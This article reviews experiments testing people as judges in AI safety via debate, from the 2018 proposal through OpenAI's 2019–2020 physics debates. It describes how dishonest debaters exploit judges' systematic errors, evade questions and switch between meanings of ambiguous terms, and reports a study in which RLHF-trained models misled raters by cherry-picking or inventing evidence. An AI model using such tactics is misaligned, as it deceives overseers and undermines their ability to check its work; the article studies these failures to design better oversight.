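# Testing people as judges of AI debate: the experiments since 2019

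## What AI safety via debate asks of its human judge

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. It is a form of scalable oversight, the field concerned with supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Debate can work only if people who hear an honest argument and a misleading one tend to side with the honest one. Since 2019, several research groups have run experiments to find out whether they do.

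### Why ratings are not enough

Developers teach language models what people want largely by having people rate the models' answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or grade answers. Developers then train a second model to predict these ratings, and train the language model to produce answers the second model rates highly.

Having people rate a machine's work suits tasks of middling difficulty. For easier tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the machine what to do. Nobody can show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but people know a good backflip when they see one, so they can rate its attempts. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing the result. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a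 model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Training on ratings then rewards whatever looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with small language models on programming tasks and on QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters had three minutes for each answer about a story. After the model was trained against a model of human ratings, raters approved its answers to the story questions 6 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more often correct. Raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. Overall, 58.5% of their verdicts after the training were wrong, which is worse than chance. On the programming tasks, where raters had ten minutes and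 could run the code, they accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after the training. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence from the stories, and their programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

The answer key for the stories came from people who read them without a time limit, so humans could judge the questions, just not in the three minutes a rater had.

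### The game

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed giving the rater help from a second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing the first system's mistakes.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

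The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debaters are copies of one model that learn by self-play, as Go programs do. They debate each other repeatedly, and the judge's verdicts determine their reward. After training, developers can take the model's answer without holding a debate. Because judging takes people a lot of time, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the training debates. That model would presumably learn people's mistakes along with their good judgment.

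"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Feeling certain is not a reason for the judge to stop, since this judge could have felt certain of Bali after Bob's first answer and of Alaska after the remark about the passport.

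In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign sides instead, giving the honest debater the correct answer to defend and the dishonest debater a wrong one. If the honest debater wins against every lie under those conditions, a system trained to win should end up honest.

### One path through a tree of arguments

Judging a debate might be much easier than answering the question, because the judge sees only a small part of the full case. The reasons for and against Bali form a tree, in which each claim invites several objections and each objection several replies. There are branches for beaches, summer temperatures in Alaska, the time of year and the merits of Hawaii. A debate follows a single path through this tree. At every fork a debater chooses the branch that most damages the opponent's case, so if Alice's opening answer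 had a fatal weakness, a strong Bob would have steered the debate there. The end of the path is therefore evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at Go who cannot tell whether a professional's move is good can still count the score at the end, and that score is evidence about the moves that led to it.

The short path depends on strict rules. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because she had committed to her first answer and Bali was a good enough reply to it. A debater also loses if any one of its claims is refuted, even if the others stand, so its opponent needs to refute only one, whereas a speaker in ordinary competitive debating has to answer everything. Irving and colleagues foresaw that judges might find this hard to accept. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge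 may still believe the moving one, and the tree argument offers Alice no remedy for that.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, to see what questions a weak judge could settle in principle. H has to run in polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "fast", which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may have unlimited computing power.

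If H works alone, it can answer the questions in the class P, which are by definition those a polynomial-time program can answer. If a single adviser can give H evidence, it can answer the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that a fast program can check. Lance Fortnow gives the everyday example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a program can check a proposed group by going through its 44,850 pairs. NP corresponds to rating finished answers, because the judge can recognise the solution but cannot find it.

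Now an opponent joins. Alice makes a statement x about the question q, Bob makes a reply y, and H reads both. With best play Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement of hers that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches the class PSPACE: all questions that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it has to run. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE by formulas of this alternating kind. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and the simulation of a deterministic physical process over an exponential number of steps.

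Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a large claim to one the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128. There are 31, and she has wrongly included 91, which is 7 × 13. The rules make her split her claim into two parts, 18 primes below 64 and 14 from 64 to 127. These add up to 32, so one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. Alice splits that half of the range, Bob points again, and after seven splits in all they are disputing a single number. The judge has only had to add, and now checks whether 91 is prime. For the primes up to a trillion, the same process takes about forty splits.

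Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Debate's advantage over rating is also a conjecture, because it depends on PSPACE being larger than NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. According to Computational Complexity, even the question of whether P equals NP was still open as of December 2026.

### A person in place of the program

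The theorem lets its user choose the judge, H, to fit the problem, and it assumes that H carries out its checks correctly. In the words of the 2018 paper, the theory models judges as "limited but free of error". A human judge can't be designed to fit the problem and will sometimes make mistakes.

Because the path is short, the whole answer depends on the last check, and a mistake there overturns everything above it. Many people would mistake 91 for a prime. A judge who does so gives Alice the win and accepts her false total of 32. Alice could have placed her extra prime at 90, but nobody would believe that 90 is prime. If she has learned how judges err, she places it at 91. A skilled liar can therefore win nearly every debate, even before a judge who is wrong about very few numbers.

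In the only experiment for which the 2018 paper gives figures, the judge was also a program. It was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest and a dishonest debater took turns to reveal. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which human judges had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won.

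The problem of the number 91 already appears in the digit game. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because a debater could easily get the classifier to label a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The classifier's errors on random pixels had no such clear pattern. Debate made the classifier a much more accurate judge, but in the remaining cases debaters exploited its particular weaknesses.

### Four assumptions about people

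In announcing its 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI conceded that humans "might simply be poor judges", either because even the simplest disputed facts are too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe. The proposal depends on four assumptions about the judge.

The judge must be able to check small facts and single steps of reasoning. Irving and colleagues state this requirement openly and are uneasy about it. They imagine a proof of several thousand pages in a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma on page 1729, Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows to one inference: this object is a left adjoint, left adjoints are unique, therefore this object is unique. Someone who has no idea what a left adjoint is can still see that the conclusion follows. It is less clear whether people can make such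 checks reliably, or follow a debate of a hundred statements even when each one makes sense alone. A debater might also include a flaw that the opponent fails to find, a worry that recurred in OpenAI's later experiments as "obfuscated arguments". And some questions may never reduce to a small fact. Weighing several kinds of evidence, for example, is hard to turn into a chain of checks unless they combine by something as simple as addition.

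The judge's mistakes must not follow a pattern that a debater can exploit. *AI safety via debate* (2018) leaves this assumption mostly implicit. Its theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors, and the surrounding discussion says only that the debaters' skill becomes the limit once the judge is good enough, without specifying how good that is or which errors matter most. One of the proposed remedies, a majority vote among several judges, helps when the judges make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one, such as thinking that 91 is prime. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* later made the condition explicit by assuming that the human answers at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions wrongly. Debaters may still steer towards the questions in that fraction, so this bound offers less protection than it seems to.

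The judge must also give up a bias when a debater points it out. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge strongly believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues raise this difficulty, and they expect skilled debaters to try both to reduce the judge's biases and to inflame them. That would help if biases are easier to reduce than to inflame, and do harm if they are harder to reduce. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, wording their instructions carefully, or finding out which questions people cannot judge and avoiding those. The last may be the most important, because a successful lie could do much more damage than a debate that ends in an honest "we cannot tell."

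The paper's case rests on its fourth assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". As worded, this is about the debaters' work. But it also depends on the judge, because a correct refutation doesn't help if the judge still finds the lie more believable. The paper makes this explicit only when it compares debate with another training method and adds the words "given a human judge". In the game of primes, Bob could ask for one more turn and write 7 × 13 = 91, which anyone can check by multiplying, but few lies about economics or medicine can be refuted so briefly.

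*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides a baseline for how people judge an AI's arguments when nobody refutes them. An AI assistant argued for an answer in conversation with participants, who never learned whether they had chosen correctly. The assistant succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Debate adds an opponent, which should lower the success rate for false answers but may also lower the rate for true answers when the opponent is the one lying.

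Irving and colleagues proposed detecting one kind of failure by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the last few statements still change which side the judge favors, the debate has not settled the question, and the verdict depends on where the length limit happened to fall.

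## The 2019 call to test people as judges

In February 2019, two researchers at OpenAI asked social scientists to test by experiment whether people can judge debates as well as the method requires. Irving and Askell (2019) explain what such an experiment would have to measure and what could spoil it. They also describe a few debates that people at OpenAI had tried among themselves, but report no formal experiment. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal.

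Irving and Askell started from the premise that people often give poor answers to direct questions about what is good or right. Quick answers reflect biases. Someone judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may know too little medicine and law, and nobody can work out the best transit system for a city on the spot. Irving and Askell believed that a right answer still exists in such cases, and suggested defining it as the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and an awareness of their own biases. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium. Debate was one of several proposed ways to get closer to it.

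### An amplifier with a threshold

The hypothesis behind debate, as Irving and Askell word it, is that optimal play results in true, useful answers. Playing well means giving the argument that a human finds most convincing, so the hypothesis is that when both debaters are as skilled as possible, the most convincing argument is also a true one. Whether this holds depends on the judge, because the rules of the game don't guarantee it.

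A judge may be biased but willing to change once a debater exposes the bias, or may be able to check facts without knowing which ones to check. An honest debater can help either of them reach answers they would not have found alone. Another judge may like hearing a prejudice confirmed, or may accept bad evidence for a cherished belief and dismiss every explanation of why it is bad. The best strategy with this judge may be to lie skilfully. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that improves strong judges and makes weak ones worse. On this view, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability.

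The 2018 paper on debate had already assumed that judges need to reach some threshold. The amplifier model also predicts that judges below the threshold can do worse with debate than without it. If that is right, an experimenter who finds that judges are 60% accurate after a debate learns little without also knowing how accurate the same judges are without one.

In a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness" and called the idea speculative. She imagined the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointing out a bias in one of her decisions. If she is rational enough, she corrects the decision, and the AI system learns from the better version. But if appeals to people's worst instincts work on them, the system learns to make more such appeals, and their judgments get worse with each round.

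Irving and Askell also had doubts about the threshold, which they called "only intuition". They wrote that there might be a very wide middle region in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, or that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. A judge could then be good enough for a debate about holidays but not for one about prime numbers, and experimenters would have to test each kind of question separately. Even if there is a single threshold, Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above or below it.

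### People in the debaters' seats

In 2019 no AI system could hold a real debate in ordinary language, and researchers had tried the method only on toy problems such as recognising digits. Irving and Askell proposed starting with experiments in which two people would debate and a third would judge. Researchers would then apply what they learned to AI debaters once these existed. Designers of computer interfaces use a similar technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person plays the part of a program, but in a debate experiment everyone would know about the substitution.

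This makes the experiment pure social science, so a psychologist can run it without knowing any machine learning. The experimenters also don't have to use the video games and simulated robots that most safety research then relied on. Irving and Askell expected the human problems to show up mainly in realistic conversations about questions of value.

Such an experiment should answer one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The task consists of the questions under debate and the information given to the debaters and the judge. The word "winning" matters because the results can depend on the debaters' skill. If experimenters recruit debaters at random and the honest ones win four debates out of five, the judges may be good, or the dishonest debaters may be beginners who would win most of their debates after a month's practice.

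The remedy is to have the debaters practise against each other, keep those who win most, and only then measure the judges. This is slow and expensive, because a new task may need new debaters or more training. Even then, there may be a better lie that nobody in the experiment has thought of.

### Nine criteria for a good task

Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a task. They mark the eighth as optional and the ninth as an ideal.

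1. The experimenters know the true answer, so that they can tell whether the judge found it.
2. Some false answer is plausible. If the truth is obvious, honest debaters win however poor the judge is.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise one could simply ask the judge.
4. A full proof of the answer is longer than the debate. A debater who can write out the whole proof has no need of the exchange.
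5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
6. The debaters have no "tells", such as a change in tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie. An AI debater may show no such signs. Experimenters can hide some of them by giving judges a finished transcript.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results, including comparisons between many versions of the rules.
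8. The task touches on a known bias, so that experimenters can see whether debate reduces or amplifies it.
9. The task resembles the questions for which people would want to use AI, for example in science or ethics.

Hardly any task meets all of these. Debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody knows, since developers could train a model directly on questions with known answers. But experimenters need to know the true answer, so they have to test debate on questions where it isn't needed and then argue that the results carry over. Requiring a known answer also makes it harder to find a plausible false one, because wrong answers often sound silly when the right answer is undisputed.

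Debaters who know much more than the judge are usually experts, who are scarce and expensive, so it is hard to collect enough data. Irving and Askell remark that experts outside law, politics and philosophy may also lie poorly, because they may have no practice in building a misleading but consistent story. In her talk, Askell added that debates about questions of probability are important to study but hard for people to judge.

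People often disagree about the right answers to questions that stir up prejudice. Irving and Askell suggest a partial solution based on a well-known study of hiring, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers under names that sounded either white or African American. The name affected the chance of a reply. In a debate version, two debaters would argue over whether to call an applicant back. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the answer should not change with the name, so experimenters could measure the bias without knowing the right answer for every applicant. Unlike the employers in the original study, the judges would know that they were taking part in an experiment.

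Choices between gambles are another well-studied source of bias. One example is whether to take $2 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. But the proof may be too short for a useful debate. Once the honest debater has shown that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3), a dishonest one may have little left to argue.

### Seven questions about judges

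Irving and Askell then ask what social scientists could find out about the judges themselves. Their questions, in order, are these:

1. How well do people judge by default? The judge here is someone picked at random and without training, but the debaters are not random, since they will have learned to help or exploit that judge.
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones? They might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time. Ideally the test would work without an answer key.
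3. Does the ability carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better, through practice, training against biases, or lessons in mapping out arguments?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best? Some biases, for instance, may shrink when a question speaks of frequencies instead of probabilities.
6. Do restrictions on the debate make it easier to judge? Calm, factual statements might help, although Irving and Askell allow that emotional ones might turn out to be easier.
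7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and should they vote, talk the debate through or review each other's reasoning?

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, bears on the question about groups. It applies to judges who decide independently between two answers. If each of three judges is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Like debate in the amplifier model, voting improves accuracy when the judges are good and reduces it when they are bad, with the threshold for voting at 50%.

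Irving and Askell modelled this research programme on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. His Good Judgment Project found amateurs, called "superforecasters", who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought. Practice improved their results, and working in teams improved them further. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved results one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that similar work would find, train or assemble "superjudges".

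The comparison gives some reason to expect that judges will differ in skill and that training will help. It gives less reason to expect that skill will transfer between subjects. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but the debates that ultimately matter most are about questions with no such check. Irving and Askell think the method can be trusted only if superjudges who prove themselves on questions with known answers keep their skill on questions without them. They note evidence that expertise often fails to carry over to other fields, but they think the ability to evaluate an argument might carry over even where knowledge does not.

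### The cat, the dog and the quantum computer

The OpenAI researchers had tried two kinds of debate by the time of the paper. The simpler one was the cat-or-dog game of 2018, in which two debaters saw a photograph and the judge saw a blank screen. The debaters could draw rectangles on the screen and say anything they liked about what was inside them. Each could also reveal a single pixel of the photograph, which was the only information guaranteed to be true.

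In one example, the photograph showed a puppy. The honest debater drew a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater marked a smaller part of the same ear, which looked pointed, and said it was a cat's. The honest debater marked another rectangle and replied that it would contain part of the cat's head if that were true, but it showed only brick. The dishonest debater said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answered that there would then have to be an edge in a further rectangle, which was all one colour, and the dishonest debater resigned.

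Letting each debater reveal only one pixel restricts them less than it seems because, as Irving and colleagues explained in 2018, a debater can also state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. An opponent who knows that the statement is false can reveal the pixel and win, so an opponent who leaves it hidden has in effect accepted the claim.

Irving and Askell did not trust the honest player's usual success in this game. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly while an honest debater only has to describe what is there. To be fair to the liar, Irving and colleagues had usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. An AI system might well invent details as fast as it can describe them, which would remove part of the honest player's advantage.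 The game also has no obvious connection to bias and is far from any realistic use.

In the second kind of debate, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, that is, whether a computer that may flip coins can quickly solve any problems that an ordinary one cannot solve quickly. The debaters could point to a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To limit unintended clues to who was lying, they wrote most of the transcript without input from the layperson, and afterwards showed it to several other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been in the room believed the dishonest debater. This judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but never noticed it, because the judge had so little chance to speak.

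In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The dishonest debater claimed that a circuit with N inputs takes roughly N² steps. The honest debater answered that nobody has a proof, but that the number of steps probably grows exponentially, as 2 to the power cN, with c between about 1/10 and 1/2. For 100 inputs, the first formula gives 10,000 steps, and the second, with c at 1/2, gives about a million billion.

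The dishonest debater said that Shor's algorithm, a famous quantum method, achieves the lower figure. Shor's algorithm actually factors numbers. The judge agreed to focus on this claim. At one point the judge admitted, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head", and asked the debaters to agree on a piece of evidence or a simple claim that could settle the matter.

The debaters ended up disputing something close to arithmetic. A quantum computer assigns each possible state a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of finding the computer in that state. The dishonest debater had described each step of the algorithm as taking a small amount from one amplitude and adding it to another. The honest debater, who was allowed to quote one sentence from Wikipedia, chose one saying that the probabilities always add up to 1. For example, the squares of 0.6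 and 0.8 add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from the larger amplitude to the smaller one makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to 0.98. The dishonest debater replied that a measurement after each step corrects the total. The honest debater objected that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit of 3,000 words.

All the judges, including several people who saw only the transcript, identified the honest debater. The debate had narrowed to a point that a patient layperson could follow, much like the outcome hoped for in the 2018 proposal. But the judge may also have relied on the debaters' conduct, and a more fluent liar might have given less away. When the dishonest debater warned that intuitions about physics are unreliable, the judge answered that someone with a compelling argument would have offered something better. Later the honest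 debater complained that the other was refusing to write down the exact operation.

Irving and Askell say that the transcript is not data. The judges who read it afterwards all saw the same debate, shaped by the first judge's questions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other debates would have gone. The two expert debates also don't show that letting the judge speak made the difference, because the question had changed too. The debate about P and BPP does show that an honest debater who knows the subject can lose because the judge has misread the question, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Askell said in her talk that people seemed to change their minds in the right direction, "but we don't really have enough data to say for sure."

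### Hopes and worries

Irving and Askell worried most that experiments would show debate working when it does not. Using human debaters makes this error likely, because many people lie badly or prefer not to lie. Training an AI system to win does not discourage lying unless lying loses debates. If only the dishonest side argues poorly, honest debaters will win because of a weakness that AI debaters would not share.

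Findings from human debaters may not carry over to AI debaters. Researchers in 2019 had no advanced systems to test, and the training methods might change before such systems arrived. Irving and Askell expected some of the knowledge to remain useful even if another method replaced debate, because that method would still have to collect judgments from people, and people would not change.

They also hoped that comparisons would be more reliable than absolute results. An experiment may not be able to prove that a set of rules leads judges to the truth, but it may show that one set is reliably better than another, which would help developers choose between them. This hope is reasonable, but weak liars can distort comparisons too. In the cat-or-dog game, rules that allow rapid questions would probably work better than rules that forbid them, but an AI that lies fluently could eliminate the difference.

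Irving and Askell argue that a negative result would be valuable and perhaps easier to believe than a positive one. They expect supervision to get harder as AI systems improve, so a method that already fails with human debaters is unlikely to do better later. Learning this early would give researchers time to try other methods and governments time to slow down dangerous development. The debate about P and BPP is a reason for some caution about negative results, because it failed through an oversight that a more capable honest debater might have avoided. Experiments therefore need strong honest debaters for a negative result to be convincing, and strong dishonest ones for a positive result.

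Irving and Askell were also optimistic because AI developers can create whatever conditions work best. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, and artificial laboratory conditions make that harder to learn. Developers can train their judges, dismiss those who remain unreliable, and prevent AI systems from answering the kinds of question that people judge badly.

### Who was asked to join

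The invitation went to experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists, and to people in neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions. OpenAI announced in a companion post, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it would hire social scientists to work on the subject full-time. Its researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and continued to meet regularly with the scholars who led it.

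Many people later took the paper's title to mean that AI safety had room for social scientists of every kind. Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, objected to this in a 2022 post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Gates estimated that there were at most about two suitable jobs a year, which required roughly a doctorate's worth of experience with experiments on people, plus programming and some knowledge of machine learning. The broad reading is understandable because the paper names so many fields, but it calls for skill in designing rigorous experiments from all of them.

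Ought, a research non-profit, was already running related experiments with people only. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters questioned an honest and a malicious expert about a music review, and passed each difficult sub-question to a new judge. One such chain ran for over two months without reaching an answer, and Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. For a simpler test, Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 structured arguments about film reviews, showing judges one step of an argument at a time. Judges caught some of the invalid arguments but disagreed widely. Accuracy on the more detailed arguments ranged from 55% to 69%, depending on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, a choice it made after seeing the data. Judges often failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing,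 and the opposing side could not point this out because the rules only allowed it to quote from the review.

At OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving responded to the call by running experiments, which they described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*.

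## OpenAI's physics debates, 2019 to 2020

Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving worked at OpenAI as a team called Reflection-Humans. In the second half of 2019 they had people play both debaters and the judge, much as the call had proposed. They compare overseeing an AI system that knows more than its overseers to hiring a physicist. If the client knows no physics and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and wrong answers. Rules that give a human expert a reason to be honest might do the same for the AI system.

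### Giving up on baselines

At first, two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with hardly any rules on content. The team planned to have many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judge the transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was the judges' accuracy before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation that argued for either the correct answer or a wrong one.

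The workers hurried through their tasks, and screening for able ones did not solve the problem. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk with the debaters, so it switched to better judges and let them join the debates. Even "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on a debate still did not reliably find the correct answer.

In theory, the honest side has a systematic advantage because it can steer the debate towards the flaw in the other side's case, but in these debates the dishonest side often managed to avoid this. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes reading and deciding. It also wanted debaters and experimenters to end up feeling that a dishonest answer is a fundamental handicap. It chose these criteria because a statistically significant gain over a baseline would not have shown that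 honesty had the expected advantage.

The team needed only a few lost debates to see that a set of rules missed this target, so it could work quickly and mostly in-house. When a dishonest debater won, the team described the trick precisely, wrote a rule against it and debated again. If a set of rules held up, the team planned to test it further with more debates, harder questions and perhaps a bounty for dishonest wins.

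Irving and Askell suspected that debate could make weak judges worse. After dropping the baselines, experimenters checked only whether judges reached 90%. If judges fell short, the experimenters could not tell whether the debate had helped too little or done harm.

### Hard questions for careful laypeople

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and melts into that same amount, while the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. It preferred physics because the concepts confuse judges, and debate will have to overcome that difficulty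 if people are to use it to supervise experts.

A good question was one that attentive judges often got wrong, debaters reliably got right, and no single argument settled at once. The debaters' confidence also had to come from understanding the problem. A question about slinkies, the toy springs, failed this requirement because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation. Other questions were dropped when someone preparing the dishonest case realised that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable.

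By 2020 the team was again using paid online judges. Those it recruited through the service Positly judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The team therefore began screening candidates with a short test, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (December 2020). Candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question wrong in a physics quiz that was much easier than the debates. The quiz kept out people who might have known the answers anyway. One question in the 2019 call was whether experimenters can tell good judges from bad, and the test was a practical attempt to answer it. But Barnes and Christiano do not compare judges who passed with judges who failed, so it is unclear how much the test helped.

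### Rules against evasion and misleading frames

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer, while the debaters repeated the most attractive parts of their cases.

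The team responded with structured debates that narrow by rule. Under the rules of late 2019, a debate went like this:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims, within a limit of 250 characters.
2. Each writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, a step the team called recursion. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose the objection.
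5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Judges were to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and judges could take as true any claim that both debaters accepted. Looking for evidence of a lie is easier than weighing two whole arguments.

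A later version of the rules changed who chooses the topic of the next round. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes described a layperson listening to two physicists who each claim to have found a flaw in the other's reasoning. The physicists know which claim to pursue, but the layperson can only guess. The new rules therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is will regain those points by winning, while a dishonest one who stalls by repeatedly raising the same question loses points each time without finding a flaw.

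Some dishonest debaters won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this framework seemed to do worse than one who had also built a case. The rule that both sides argue simultaneously and then both attack was meant to remove this advantage. It did not fully solve the problem, because narrowing the debate to one claim doesn't expose the error if every claim is true. In 2020 the team added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round and explain why the claims do not support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano call this a meta-debate.

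Statements about probability needed their own rule. Suppose an event is 98% likely and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who rewards the answer closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The team switched to scores based on how much the evidence favoured one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater gains about 0.03 bits when the event happens and loses about 7.6 bits when it does not, so the honest debater scores better on average.

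### The iceberg's two meanings

Narrow rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem. Nobody can define an unfamiliar concept exactly in 250 characters, so a liar can use a phrase with two meanings and later choose whichever is convenient. Suppose the liar argues that X is true and that X implies Y. On the first reading, X is true but does not imply Y. On the second, X implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges the truth of X, the liar defends the first reading. If the opponent challenges the implication, the liar switches to the second. The judge cannot simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters cannot avoid it either.

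This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. An iceberg containing 900 grams of ice displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water as long as it floats. If the air bubble accounts for 500 cubic centimetres and the ice for 400, the ice will sink after the air escapes until it displaces all 900 on its own. The displacement of the ice more than doubles, but the total stays the same, so no water spills.

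The dishonest debater referred only to the ice when defending the claim that displacement increases, but to the whole object, including the air, when defending the claim that water spills. The honest debater could try to explain this switch to the judge, but that did not work reliably within the character limit.

Barnes first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would be far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that has no information about what happened later. This became cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the relevant statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack. The questioner may ask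 several times, perhaps ten, and pick an answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

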